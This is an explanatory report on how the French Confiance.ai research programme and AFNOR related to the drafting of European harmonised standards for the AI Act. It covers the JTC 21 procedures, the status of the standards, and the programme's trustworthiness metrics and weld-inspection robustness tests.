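# Confiance.ai and the European standards for the AI Act

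## What Confiance.ai was and how European AI standards are made

Confiance.ai was a French research programme that ran from 2021 to 2024. Industrial companies and research institutes used it to develop methods for engineering trustworthy AI for critical systems, meaning products and services in which an accident, breakdown or error could seriously harm people or property. Its thirteen founding members were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research organisations (the CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX, which ran the programme). Its four-year budget was 45 million euros, according to the launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021). In the release, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, then the minister in charge of transport, put the state's contribution at 30 million. The state's money came from the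 Programme d'investissements d'avenir, a public investment programme. IRT SystemX later credited France 2030, the national investment plan that followed it.

The partners set out to build a platform of software tools, but in March 2024 they presented something somewhat broader, an engineering method that follows an AI component from design to operation, with a catalogue of components for jobs such as managing data, testing robustness and quantifying uncertainty. They tried these on their own problems. Renault, for instance, applied them to an AI system that inspects welds on vehicle frames, which its quality managers had hesitated to use, especially on critical welds. By March 2024 nearly fifty companies, laboratories and start-ups had joined, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). The programme closed at the end of that year. A follow-up project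 on generative and hybrid AI began in 2026, according to IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026). The project's tools are meant to complement those of a new body, the European Trustworthy AI Association.

### Standards were another body's job

The programme's backers tied it to European law from the beginning. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2021, a few months after the research had started, and the launch release already promised a "technical" framework for the coming rules. In October 2021 a second release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), included a section on the programme's contribution to the AI Act. There the partners offered technical solutions to help companies comply, but did not offer to write standards.

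This was because the French government had split up the work. Confiance.ai was part of a state initiative, the Grand Défi ("grand challenge") on securing, certifying and making AI systems reliable. Its director, Julien Chiaroni (2021), in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes*, named three problems: how to design these systems safely, how to evaluate them well enough to guarantee their behaviour, and how to create the standards that certification would eventually need. Confiance.ai worked on design. A project named PRISSMA worked on evaluation, as PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* explains. The standards went to AFNOR, the French national standards body, which drew up a roadmap for them.

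Sources describe this division slightly differently. Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, puts both technology and application under Confiance.ai, while the programme's own white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), published under Michel Morvan, treats the evaluation of applications as a separate pillar. Both treat standards as a separate pillar outside Confiance.ai.

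So any result from the programme could only enter a standard through a committee run by another organisation. In the white paper's summary, the partners describe contributing to regulatory initiatives "technologically, methodologically and in support of standards", and IRT SystemX called the programme an active participant in recommending norms, but neither statement names a standard. The partners also hoped to make their method a "global de facto standard", which would come from widespread use and not need a committee's approval.

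### From request to presumption of conformity

The AI Act places its main technical requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A provider must manage risks, keep logs and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the law does not set the tests or thresholds. Harmonised standards supply that detail. These are European standards that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption extends only to the legal requirements the standard covers. Within those limits, public authorities bear the burden of disproving conformity, according to the European Commission's questions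 and answers on the subject. Companies can still comply by other means, but with less certainty.

The process starts when the European Commission sends the European standards bodies a formal order, called a standardisation request. It sent the one for AI in May 2023 to CEN and to CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. The AI Act did not become law until more than a year later, so the Commission based the request on its own proposal for the Act and later amended the request. The request has ten subjects. The table pairs each with the document whose title fits it best in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, issued in July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard and becomes "EN" when the standard is adopted.

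| Subject of the request | Closest document by title | State |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284 (and prEN 18283 on bias) | Draft |
| Record keeping through logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency and information for users | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision only) | Draft |
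| Robustness | No such title among the major projects listed | – |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The gap on robustness in the Luxembourg list matters for Confiance.ai, which put much of its effort into that property. The gap does not prove that nobody is working on robustness, since the list covers only major projects and a standard can deal with a subject its title doesn't mention.

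CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that they had set up in June 2021. Danish Standards provides its secretariat. The committee's working groups consist of experts from industry, universities and civil society, who join by applying to a national standards body. For an engineer at Thales or a researcher at the CEA, that normally means AFNOR and its AI standards commission. Experts can then propose text, object to other people's text and argue over verbs, which matter because "shall" creates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A method from a research project might become a requirement, a recommendation or an example in a non-binding annex.

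Commission officials also attend the meetings, as "European Counsellors", to keep the drafts in line with the law, but they do not write them. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts seventeen partner and liaison organisations that may comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the consumer body ANEC. Outsiders have trouble learning who the experts work for. The European Commission has had to answer a complaint to the European Ombudsman about access to the experts' affiliations, and on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in AI standards work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

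Once a working group has a mature draft, CEN and CENELEC put it out to public enquiry, which the national standards bodies run in their own countries. This is the most open stage of the procedure. Anyone from a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). However, in slides that the Council of the EU has made available, JTC 21 asks national bodies to make sure that the comments they submit reflect a national consensus. A French company with an unusual view therefore has to persuade other French participants first.

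The working group then settles the comments in resolution meetings, and the national bodies formally vote on the final text. Experts don't vote individually; AFNOR votes for France, DIN for Germany, and so on. Research consortia have no vote either. Formally, Confiance.ai could only supply arguments to experts who were also in AFNOR's commission, and they could try to shape the French position.

Delays have changed this procedure for some of the AI standards. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the ordinary working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was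 positive, there would be no formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC defended this as a balance between speed and inclusiveness, and the enquiry does stay open to everyone. But a comment on such a draft may change nothing in the first edition, which is the one companies will buy. The measures also leave the writing to fewer people, so having an expert in the drafting group matters more than it used to.

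After adoption, the text goes back to the Commission, which checks whether it meets the law's requirements. An annex to each standard helps by matching its clauses to those requirements. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only on publication, and until then the standard is just a voluntary document.

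### The international committee

When JTC 21 was set up, SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, was already at work. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) describes the new committee as a way of supporting SC 42's activities. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité.

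The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, and similar arrangements between the other bodies, allow international texts to become part of the European collection. A European standard can refer to an international one, or JTC 21 can adopt the whole document. It adopted ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine learning systems, as EN ISO/IEC 23053, and it also adopted a technical report on bias, listed in AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. The committees can also develop a text together from the start. A research programme therefore has a second way to influence European standards, because JTC 21 may later adopt or refer to an SC 42 document that contains ideas from its partners' experts. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity, which still depends on the Commission citing the standard.

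The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but for the AI Act they often have not. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organisation set up a management system for AI. The Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) noted that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards under the Act jointly with ISO and IEC. International work therefore only partly influences the harmonised standards, and a contribution to SC 42 is weak evidence of a contribution to the European text on the same subject.

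### The position in December 2026

Only one of the standards that the Commission requested has completed the process: EN 18286, which specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 that its public enquiry would start within weeks. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and at the end of July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records the citation as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, in force on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión*.

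That took almost three and a half years from request to citation. Confiance.ai closed about a year before the enquiry on this draft was due to open, so the programme itself could not have commented on it, though its former partners could.

The other requested standards are still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, and their later target was the last quarter of 2026. The Commission has requested no standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It instead points providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. It has also proposed reforming the whole standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies more say, as EUbusiness'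 *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported.

In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and gave the delay in standards as one of their reasons. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were to start on that date too, or a year later for AI in regulated products. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

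Not all of Confiance.ai's industries fall under those rules directly. Aircraft and road vehicles are listed in Section B of Annex I, where the Act leaves most requirements to each sector's own legislation, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there too. Lawmakers expect the sectoral laws to include equivalent requirements eventually. For products that remain directly under the Act, they want the Commission to request further standards based on the harmonised ones it has cited. The wording JTC 21 chooses now could therefore reappear in later standards for particular products. Machinery makers may also rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until their own sector has some.

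## How AFNOR prepared the French position

Before France comments on a European draft, companies and laboratories work out their differences in AFNOR's AI standards commission. Louis Morilhat of AFNOR told the cybersecurity outlet InCyber that the commission's purpose is to define and promote the French position on AI standards and to draw attention to French initiatives. The commission decides what France will propose, support or oppose in JTC 21 and SC 42.

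### How a company's view becomes France's

Under *Décret no 2009-697 du 16 juin 2009 relatif à la normalisation* (2009), a committee attached to AFNOR is responsible for settling French positions in consultation with everyone concerned. Separate commissions for each subject do the daily work, following the procedures in *Règles pour la normalisation française* (2017).

Companies, laboratories, associations and other bodies appoint a commission's members to speak for them. Each member declares an interest, which depends on their organisation's role in the commission's subject. A carmaker counts as a manufacturer in the commission on road vehicles but as a user in the one on screws and bolts, because it buys them. Similarly, Thales might count as a maker of AI systems and Renault as a user, because of its weld inspections. The commission works by consensus.

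If Renault, for example, found a test in a JTC 21 draft impractical, its representative could raise the problem in the French commission. If the other members accepted the point, it would become a French comment, and French experts would defend it in the JTC 21 working group. The commission chooses these experts from its members, though it can exceptionally send an outsider to a single meeting. An expert who leaves the commission also loses their seat in the working group. For meetings of the full European committee, the commission picks a delegation and records its mandate in the minutes. AFNOR can also lobby other countries' standards bodies on the delegation's behalf.

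A proposal for a new standard follows much the same path. Anyone with an interest in the subject can make one, the commission decides whether to take it up, and JTC 21's national members then vote on whether to start the project.

### The mandate and the roadmap

In May 2021, as part of the Grand Défi, the French state asked AFNOR to prepare the standards needed to certify critical AI systems. The state provided 1.2 million euros, a twenty-fifth of what it put into Confiance.ai. AFNOR was to write a national strategy, increase French influence and involve more small companies and researchers. That summer it consulted 260 French participants from the field and used the results to draw up a roadmap with six lines of work.

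The roadmap dates from spring 2022, most likely April. The French news site ActuIA reported it as a recent publication in an article that an index page, ActuIA's *Patrick Bezombes*, dates to 25 April 2022. InCyber also gives April. *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report by AFNOR and Hub France IA on workshops they ran together, gives March 2021. This can't be right, since the state had not yet given AFNOR the job and the consultation had not taken place. Fauroux (2025), in *IA*, a set of AFNOR slides, puts the mandate first, then the consultation, then the finished programme. "March 2021" may be a slip for March 2022.

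AFNOR wrote its roadmap after the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. This probably explains why so much of the roadmap overlaps with the standardisation request that the Commission sent in 2023.

| Axis of the roadmap | What AFNOR wanted | Closest subjects in the 2023 request |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Definitions, technical requirements, metrics and checks for each priority characteristic | Robustness, transparency, cybersecurity |
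| Governance and management | Quality and risk management systems in companies | Risk management, quality management |
| Oversight and reporting | Ways for people to take over at critical moments, and reporting of major incidents | Human oversight, monitoring after sale |
| Certification bodies | Staff, methods and tools able to assess AI systems | Conformity assessment |
| Digital tools | Standards for simulation and the synthetic data it produces | None |
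| Access to standards | A platform for consulting French organisations | None |

The priority characteristics were security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness, which included non-discrimination. Explainability and fairness are not separate subjects in the request, although JTC 21 is drafting a standard on bias. Caroline de Condé, who ran AFNOR's Grand Défi project, told InCyber in 2022 that France was behind two European proposals, for a unified approach to the characteristics of trustworthy AI and for a catalogue of risks.

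AFNOR and Confiance.ai's most visible joint appearance was at a conference on 10 March 2022, shortly before the roadmap came out. They hosted it with BDVA, a European association for data and AI, during France's presidency of the Council of the EU. Elena Santiago Cid, director general of CEN and CENELEC, moderated a round table on regulation and standards. The panel included a Commission official responsible for standards policy, a board member of the European cloud project Gaia-X, a representative of the start-up association France Digitale and the co-head of Dawex, a data exchange company. According to CEN and CENELEC, the panellists agreed that standards could help trustworthy AI spread, that small companies should join standards work early, and that national, European and international efforts had to fit together.

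Confiance.ai appeared at the conference alongside the people who commission and manage European standards, but nobody from the programme sat on that panel, and CEN and CENELEC reported no technical proposal from it. The conference is good evidence that the programme and AFNOR cooperated, but it does little to show that any research result reached a draft standard.

### The bet on international standards

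For governance, AFNOR looked to ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, both of which SC 42 was then writing. ActuIA wrote in its summary of the roadmap that both could become worldwide references, as ISO 9001 had for quality management, and then harmonised European standards. Neither has become a harmonised standard.

JTC 21 declined to develop two standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributed this to "the specificities of the European context". According to JTC 21's internal dashboard, which ETUC attached, the committee had approved a step towards adopting ISO/IEC 42001, although the Commission had rejected the standard and Belgium voted against the step. The dashboard also showed that the committee was no longer sure it needed to adopt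 the standard. JTC 21 did adopt ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard, but it was also drafting its own text on risk management for the Act.

ETUC did not spell out the European specificities, but other documents make them fairly clear. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) lists support for EU legislation, principles and values as part of the committee's mission. According to the magazine The European Files, the Commission's request focuses particularly on risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is built around the organisation that uses it. According to the AFNOR slides, a company following the standard sets its own objectives and assesses risks to itself, such as damage to its image, as well as effects on individuals and society. It then works through a list of controls and may leave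 some out if it justifies doing so.

That freedom suits a voluntary certificate better than a binding law. A joint text would also have needed support from countries outside the EU, which have no particular reason to write their standards around a European law.

Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that the proposed Act and the draft request both tied standards to fundamental rights without giving guidelines on how the two should relate. The European committee, JTC 21, had to work out that relationship itself.

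The committee kept using international work elsewhere. Its dashboard set out a policy of building on international texts wherever possible, to limit divergence and save time, and it was developing a logging standard with SC 42. ETUC reported that most of the eleven AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 came from ISO and IEC. Even the new European quality management standard was supposed to build on ISO/IEC 42001, among others. AFNOR had correctly expected the international documents to be useful, but it was wrong about their legal status, which it had to guess because it published the roadmap a year before the Commission sent its request. French experts who had won an argument in SC 42 now had to make it again in JTC 21.

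### Who speaks for France

If large companies do most of the talking in AFNOR's commission, AFNOR may be presenting their preferences to Europe as the French position. Companies like Airbus and Thales can pay people to attend standards meetings for years, which most start-ups can't afford to do.

Patrick Bezombes, who chaired the French commission when the roadmap came out, told ActuIA that contributing was "not reserved for large groups, quite the contrary". He argued that start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) had to make themselves heard because the choices would directly affect their business.

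The rules mostly support him. Commissions are open to all interested parties, and whoever runs one must make their best efforts to balance its membership, with particular attention to small firms. The 2009 decree forbids charging SMEs to take part if they have fewer than 250 employees and don't belong substantially to a larger group. Trade unions, public research institutions and recognised consumer and environmental associations are also exempt from fees. France Digitale, which represents start-ups, describes itself in *Our work on standardisation* as a permanent member of the AI commission.

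However, the rules' definition of balance has a weakness. Its interest categories are based on role, so a commission with a good mix of makers, users and testers could still consist largely of big companies.

A company can't make much use of its right to attend if it doesn't know what the commission is for. AFNOR and Hub France IA tried to address this through a sixteen-month project that started in October 2022, with support from France Digitale. They had already held two introductory sessions that summer, with a total of 112 attendances. They then held nine online meetings between October 2022 and April 2023, on subjects such as risk, ethics, compliance and the environmental cost of AI. Participants wrote their views on shared digital boards, anonymously if they wished, and the organisers then rated the "maturity" of AI users and AI providers as low, medium or high.

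The organisers judged that users knew too little about regulation and had no knowledge of standards, though they added that users sit at the end of the supply chain and don't need training in the standards for designing AI systems. Providers did better, with a high rating on bias, which they already had to control to make their models perform well. But they worried about the cost of buying and implementing standards, and thought small organisations would struggle to bear it. The exemption from participation fees covers neither expense.

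Companies also complained that the documents were hard to read. Those with few resources had trouble even identifying which documents applied to them, let alone understanding them or fitting them into their daily work. They also feared that general AI standards and industry-specific ones would overlap or leave gaps. The organisers concluded that companies, especially start-ups and SMEs, had not committed the resources to understand and prepare for the coming requirements, and they expected a bottleneck once the Act arrived. Their recommendations included criteria for trustworthy AI with metrics that small companies could apply.

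The exercise was modest. The nine meetings drew 251 attendances, or about 28 each, counting people again for each meeting they attended. The report does not break attendance down by company size or explain how the organisers arrived at their ratings, and most of the discussions took place before the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023. But people who accept an invitation to an online meeting about standards are probably better informed than those who ignore it, so if the organisers found this audience unprepared, the rest of French business was probably no better prepared.

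Company size may not be the only factor that determines who influences standards. Franck Gambelli of UIMM, the French metal industry's employers' federation, complained that the companies that would use AI in their workshops were still barely visible to standards writers. Gambelli (2022), in *Que peut-on attendre de la normalisation en matière d'intelligence artificielle ?*, argued that these companies, "and not only SMEs", found it hard to feed their experience into standards. Workers' unions had the same problem. He wanted AI specialists to write standards for the core technology, but thought that standards for its use in machines needed people who knew machine safety. He represents employers and was openly hostile to parts of the AI Act, but his complaint suggests that adding a few more start-ups would not make the commission representative.

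Bezombes was right about who may take part, but the workshops showed that many of the people he was inviting were not ready to do so. Neither his answer nor the workshops show how much large companies shaped French comments. Establishing that would require the AFNOR commission's membership list and a record of who proposed what. A shortage of experts also gives more weight to those who take part. Lauriane Aufrant, a French expert in JTC 21, wrote in StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant* that the pool of experts seemed too small for the European Commission's request, and she started outreach and training sessions to enlarge it.

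The national strategy that followed, *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, commits France to working actively in both SC 42 and JTC 21. It also reverses the direction AFNOR had hoped for in 2022. France now wants to put European ethical principles into international standards, with requirements on transparency, risk management and fundamental rights, and to lead the effort to add sustainability. Another stated aim is to make French AI products more competitive.

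The strategy also includes a promise of simpler access to standards for SMEs and a target of producing a strategic standard in under twelve months without excluding anyone. EN 18286 took three and a half years. Many of France's active standards experts, across all subjects, are close to retirement. The strategy's remedies include making standards work count towards a career and encouraging companies to appoint a "Chief Standardization Officer". Large groups can create such a post far more easily than start-ups can, so this could widen the gap found in the workshops, unless small firms do get simpler access.

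## What the programme had to offer: trustworthiness attributes and their measurement

French experts could take a Confiance.ai result to a standards committee only if they could write it as definitions, requirements and tests. The programme's best candidate was its method for assessing trustworthiness. The partners divided trustworthiness into attributes such as robustness and explainability, looked for a definition and metrics for each, and planned to combine the results into one assessment.

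Agnès Delaborde, who worked at LNE, France's national laboratory for metrology and testing, presented *Can we measure trust?* (Delaborde, 2022) at SafeAI, an academic workshop on AI safety. She argued that nobody can measure trust in the strict sense, because parts of it are subjective or vague. She thought people could still assess it, using scores where these exist. Accuracy and reliability already had several scores, but safety, auditability and absence of bias did not even have full definitions. She wanted definitions clear enough for developers to verify their own work and for outside inspectors to know exactly what to check.

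Her last slide listed the partners' next steps, which were to build an overall trustworthiness score, try it on the programme's industrial cases, and transfer it to SC 42, the international committee. This is clear evidence that they meant the work to end up in a standard, though the slide names no particular document.

### Dividing up trustworthiness

A year later, *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) described the method in more detail. The team, which included Delaborde, came from Thales, IRT SystemX, LNE, the CEA and Valeo. Following a draft ISO/IEC standard, they defined trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

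They began by arranging the attributes in a tree with four main branches. Technology covers properties of the system itself, such as accuracy, robustness, safety and security. Interaction includes usability and explainability, and ethics includes fairness, privacy and environmental impact. The last branch covers audit, certification and other work by third parties. Some attributes could fit on more than one branch, and the team admitted that its choice was arbitrary. An earlier poster by Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, had sorted a similar set by engineering discipline, with robustness under safety and cybersecurity.

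Each attribute then needs a metric or another method of evaluation. Some metrics are simple, such as the completeness of a dataset, which is the share of entries that are not missing. Others have a formula but still depend on expert judgement. The team scored the timeliness of data as (1 − age / shelf life) raised to a power *s*, where experts choose both the shelf life and *s*. Data halfway through its shelf life scores 0.5 if *s* is 1 and 0.25 if *s* is 2. For explainability, the team found no agreed method or scale, and people have to judge how good an explanation is.

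Next, assessors convert every result to a scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (the system fully satisfies the criterion). They must do this before they can combine the attributes. Somebody has to decide how satisfactory a given error rate is, so the team recommended MACBETH, a technique for building such scales from stakeholders' judgements.

### Robustness in Renault's weld inspection

Robustness shows how far the method can go. Mattioli and colleagues started from an old IEEE definition, the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. They then gave a mathematical version for a single input. A model *M* is locally robust at an input *x* if every altered input *x′* within a distance δ gets the same answer:

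d(x, x′) ≤ δ ⇒ M(x) = M(x′)

For example, a slightly blurrier photo of a weld should get the same verdict. The team also defined global robustness, which covers all inputs, but conceded that it could be difficult or impossible to verify in practice.

Even the local definition of robustness does not require correct answers. A model that passes a defective weld, and keeps passing it however blurry the photo gets, is perfectly robust at that point. Distance is also an awkward measure of change, because rotating a photo changes nearly every pixel but leaves the weld as it was. A useful test therefore has to include the right answers and describe changes that happen on a production line.

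*Renault Welding inspection*, from the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, describes an AI system that labels each photo of a weld "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown". A human operator reviews every photo not labelled OK. The system must never label a defective weld OK. It has to work within a stated range of conditions: brightness between 60 and 140 lumens, rotation of up to 10 degrees either way, a shift of up to 5 millimetres (about 100 pixels) and varying blur. Outside that range, it should label the photo "unknown". The dataset has about 114,000 photos, and only 1.4% show defects. Accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure here, because a model that labelled every weld OK would be right 98.6% of the time.

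During the programme, the research institute CEA-List used its AIMOS software to compare models on poor-quality photos of Renault's rear-axle welds. AIMOS checks whether a known change to the input, such as blur or overexposure, wrongly changes the output.

A fuller public test came from an open competition that IRT SystemX announced in *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025), after the programme had closed. Under its *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the organisers altered test photos by increasing amounts and measured the model's performance at each level. They then took the area under the curve of performance against level of alteration, so a model that performs well under mild blur but fails under heavy blur gets partial credit. The robustness score weights blur and brightness at 0.3 each, and rotation and shift at 0.2 each.

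At first the organisers measured performance by precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Precision doesn't account for the positive cases a model misses, and in June 2025 they switched to the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and missed cases.

The limits of the tests are less convincing. The organisers set the limits for blur and brightness by eye, stopping when they could no longer see the weld. They rotated photos by up to 30 degrees, three times the limit in the case description. But they shifted them by no more than 20 pixels along each axis, a fifth of the distance the description allows. Neither document explains the difference. So a model could get an excellent score for shifts without being tested on the larger ones allowed by the case description.

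### The trouble with one score

Mattioli and colleagues wanted to combine the attributes into an overall assessment, and the obvious way is a weighted sum. An invented example shows the danger:

| Attribute | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Robustness | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.72 |

This system passes if the pass mark is 0.70, but fails badly if robustness must score at least 0.60. In the sum, good accuracy and clear explanations can offset the poor robustness of a model that stops working when the lighting changes.

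The weighted sum assumes that criteria are independent, which the team called "a major limitation" because criteria often interact in practice. It proposed using a method such as the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of attributes as well as to single ones. The calculation starts with the lowest score, which all the attributes reach, then adds each increase to the next score up, multiplied by the weight given to the group of attributes that reach that score.

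In the example, all three attributes reach 0.40, accuracy and explainability both reach 0.90, and accuracy alone reaches 0.95. If the pair has a weight of 0.6 and accuracy alone has 0.4, the total is 0.40 + (0.50 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.72, the same as before. But stakeholders who see little value in accuracy and explainability without robustness might give the pair a weight of 0.3 and accuracy alone 0.2. The total then drops to 0.56 and the system fails.

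The drawback is that somebody has to choose all those weights, six for three attributes and 1,022 for ten. A separate minimum for each attribute would be much easier to explain to a manufacturer and for an inspector to check.

In 2023 the team described aggregation as "work in progress". Two years later the weld competition still used a weighted mean of six scores, with weights of 0.30 for performance, 0.25 for robustness, 0.20 for spotting photos outside the intended conditions, 0.15 for handling uncertainty, and 0.05 each for coping with new weld types and with gradual change. The protocol states no minimum for any of the six scores. A model that scored 0.40 out of 1 for robustness and full marks for everything else would get 85 out of 100 overall.

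The competition's entrants reached the same figure, 85, up from 30, after more than a thousand submissions, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The association doesn't break that figure down, so it is weak evidence of robustness. The organisers protected against the worst error in another way, with a cost table that assigns 3,000 to passing a defective weld and only 30 to rejecting a good one. This scoring is probably good enough for ranking competitors, but not for deciding whether a product is safe to sell.

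### What the Commission's researchers wanted

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls for standards that focus on risks to people, cover a product's whole life, and contain verifiable requirements. Guidance alone would not be enough for a presumption of conformity. The brief gives its authors' views and is not an official Commission position.

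The JRC accepted that standards might not be able to set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. For accuracy, it wanted rules on how to choose metrics and thresholds and how to show that the choice was suitable. For robustness, it wanted standards to help providers define metrics that fit a system's use and risks, and to specify the test conditions.

The programme's work on single attributes fits what the JRC wanted well. The weld case goes from the system's purpose to its operating conditions and then to tests, which is roughly the reasoning the JRC expected from providers. The overall score fits much less well. The Act makes accuracy and robustness separate requirements, so a provider can't trade one for the other, and the JRC did not ask for a combined score. It did want standards to make trade-offs between requirements explicit, and the tree might help with that.

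*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the Act, argued that the planned standards were still too general, because robustness depends on what should stay stable, what might disturb it and where the system operates. The paper proposes several layers of standards to account for this context. The weld tests suggest what a detailed layer could contain, but also that little of it would apply to other products, since a rotation limit for weld photos does not help someone testing a medical device.

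### JTC 21's matching text

JTC 21 had its own trustworthiness project, which Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) listed as "Artificial Intelligence trustworthiness characterisation". That title would also have suited the programme's tree. By 2024 Portail Qualité was listing a trustworthiness "framework" instead.

The committee sent national experts a working draft on 12 November 2024 and gave them until 10 December to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). The draft was a single document at that stage, with general requirements and links to more detailed standards. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* says it was also supposed to include a method for adapting the requirements to particular domains and applications. It had to cover five of the Commission's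 ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness (StandICT.eu, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*).

JTC 21 then divided the trustworthiness framework into parts more than once. In 2025, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards body, ISS. Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. In March 2026, ISS listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. The listings are not always up to date. One DIN page still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency.

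The latest version has five parts:

| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft for public enquiry, May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft listed for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | German project began on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | German project began on 4 August 2026 |

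Accuracy and robustness now have their own projects, according to DIN and its page on Part 5. Robustness seemed to be missing because the Luxembourg list from July 2026 stops at Part 3. Confiance.ai had the most to offer on metrics for accuracy and robustness, and these subjects are the furthest behind.

The draft of Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sets requirements for deciding which events an AI system should log, reviewing that choice, and storing and protecting the logs. The events include signs of hazardous situations and of substantial changes to the system. The draft also makes SC 42's logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, part of its requirements. Smith (2026) discusses this division of labour in *Two standards, one architecture*. The draft's table of contents lists no attribute tree or trust score.

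### Similar subjects, common ancestors

Most of the programme's attributes have a counterpart in the committees' work, at least by title. Most also have an older source. These sources include ISO and IEC documents and ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI.

| Programme's attribute | Closest standards work | Older source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | ALTAI |
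| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | ALTAI; ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) |
| Transparency | EN 18229-2 | ALTAI; ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) |
| Human control | EN 18229-3 | ALTAI |
| Traceability | EN 18229-1, on logging | ALTAI |
| Security | prEN 18282 | ALTAI; ISO/IEC TR 24028 |
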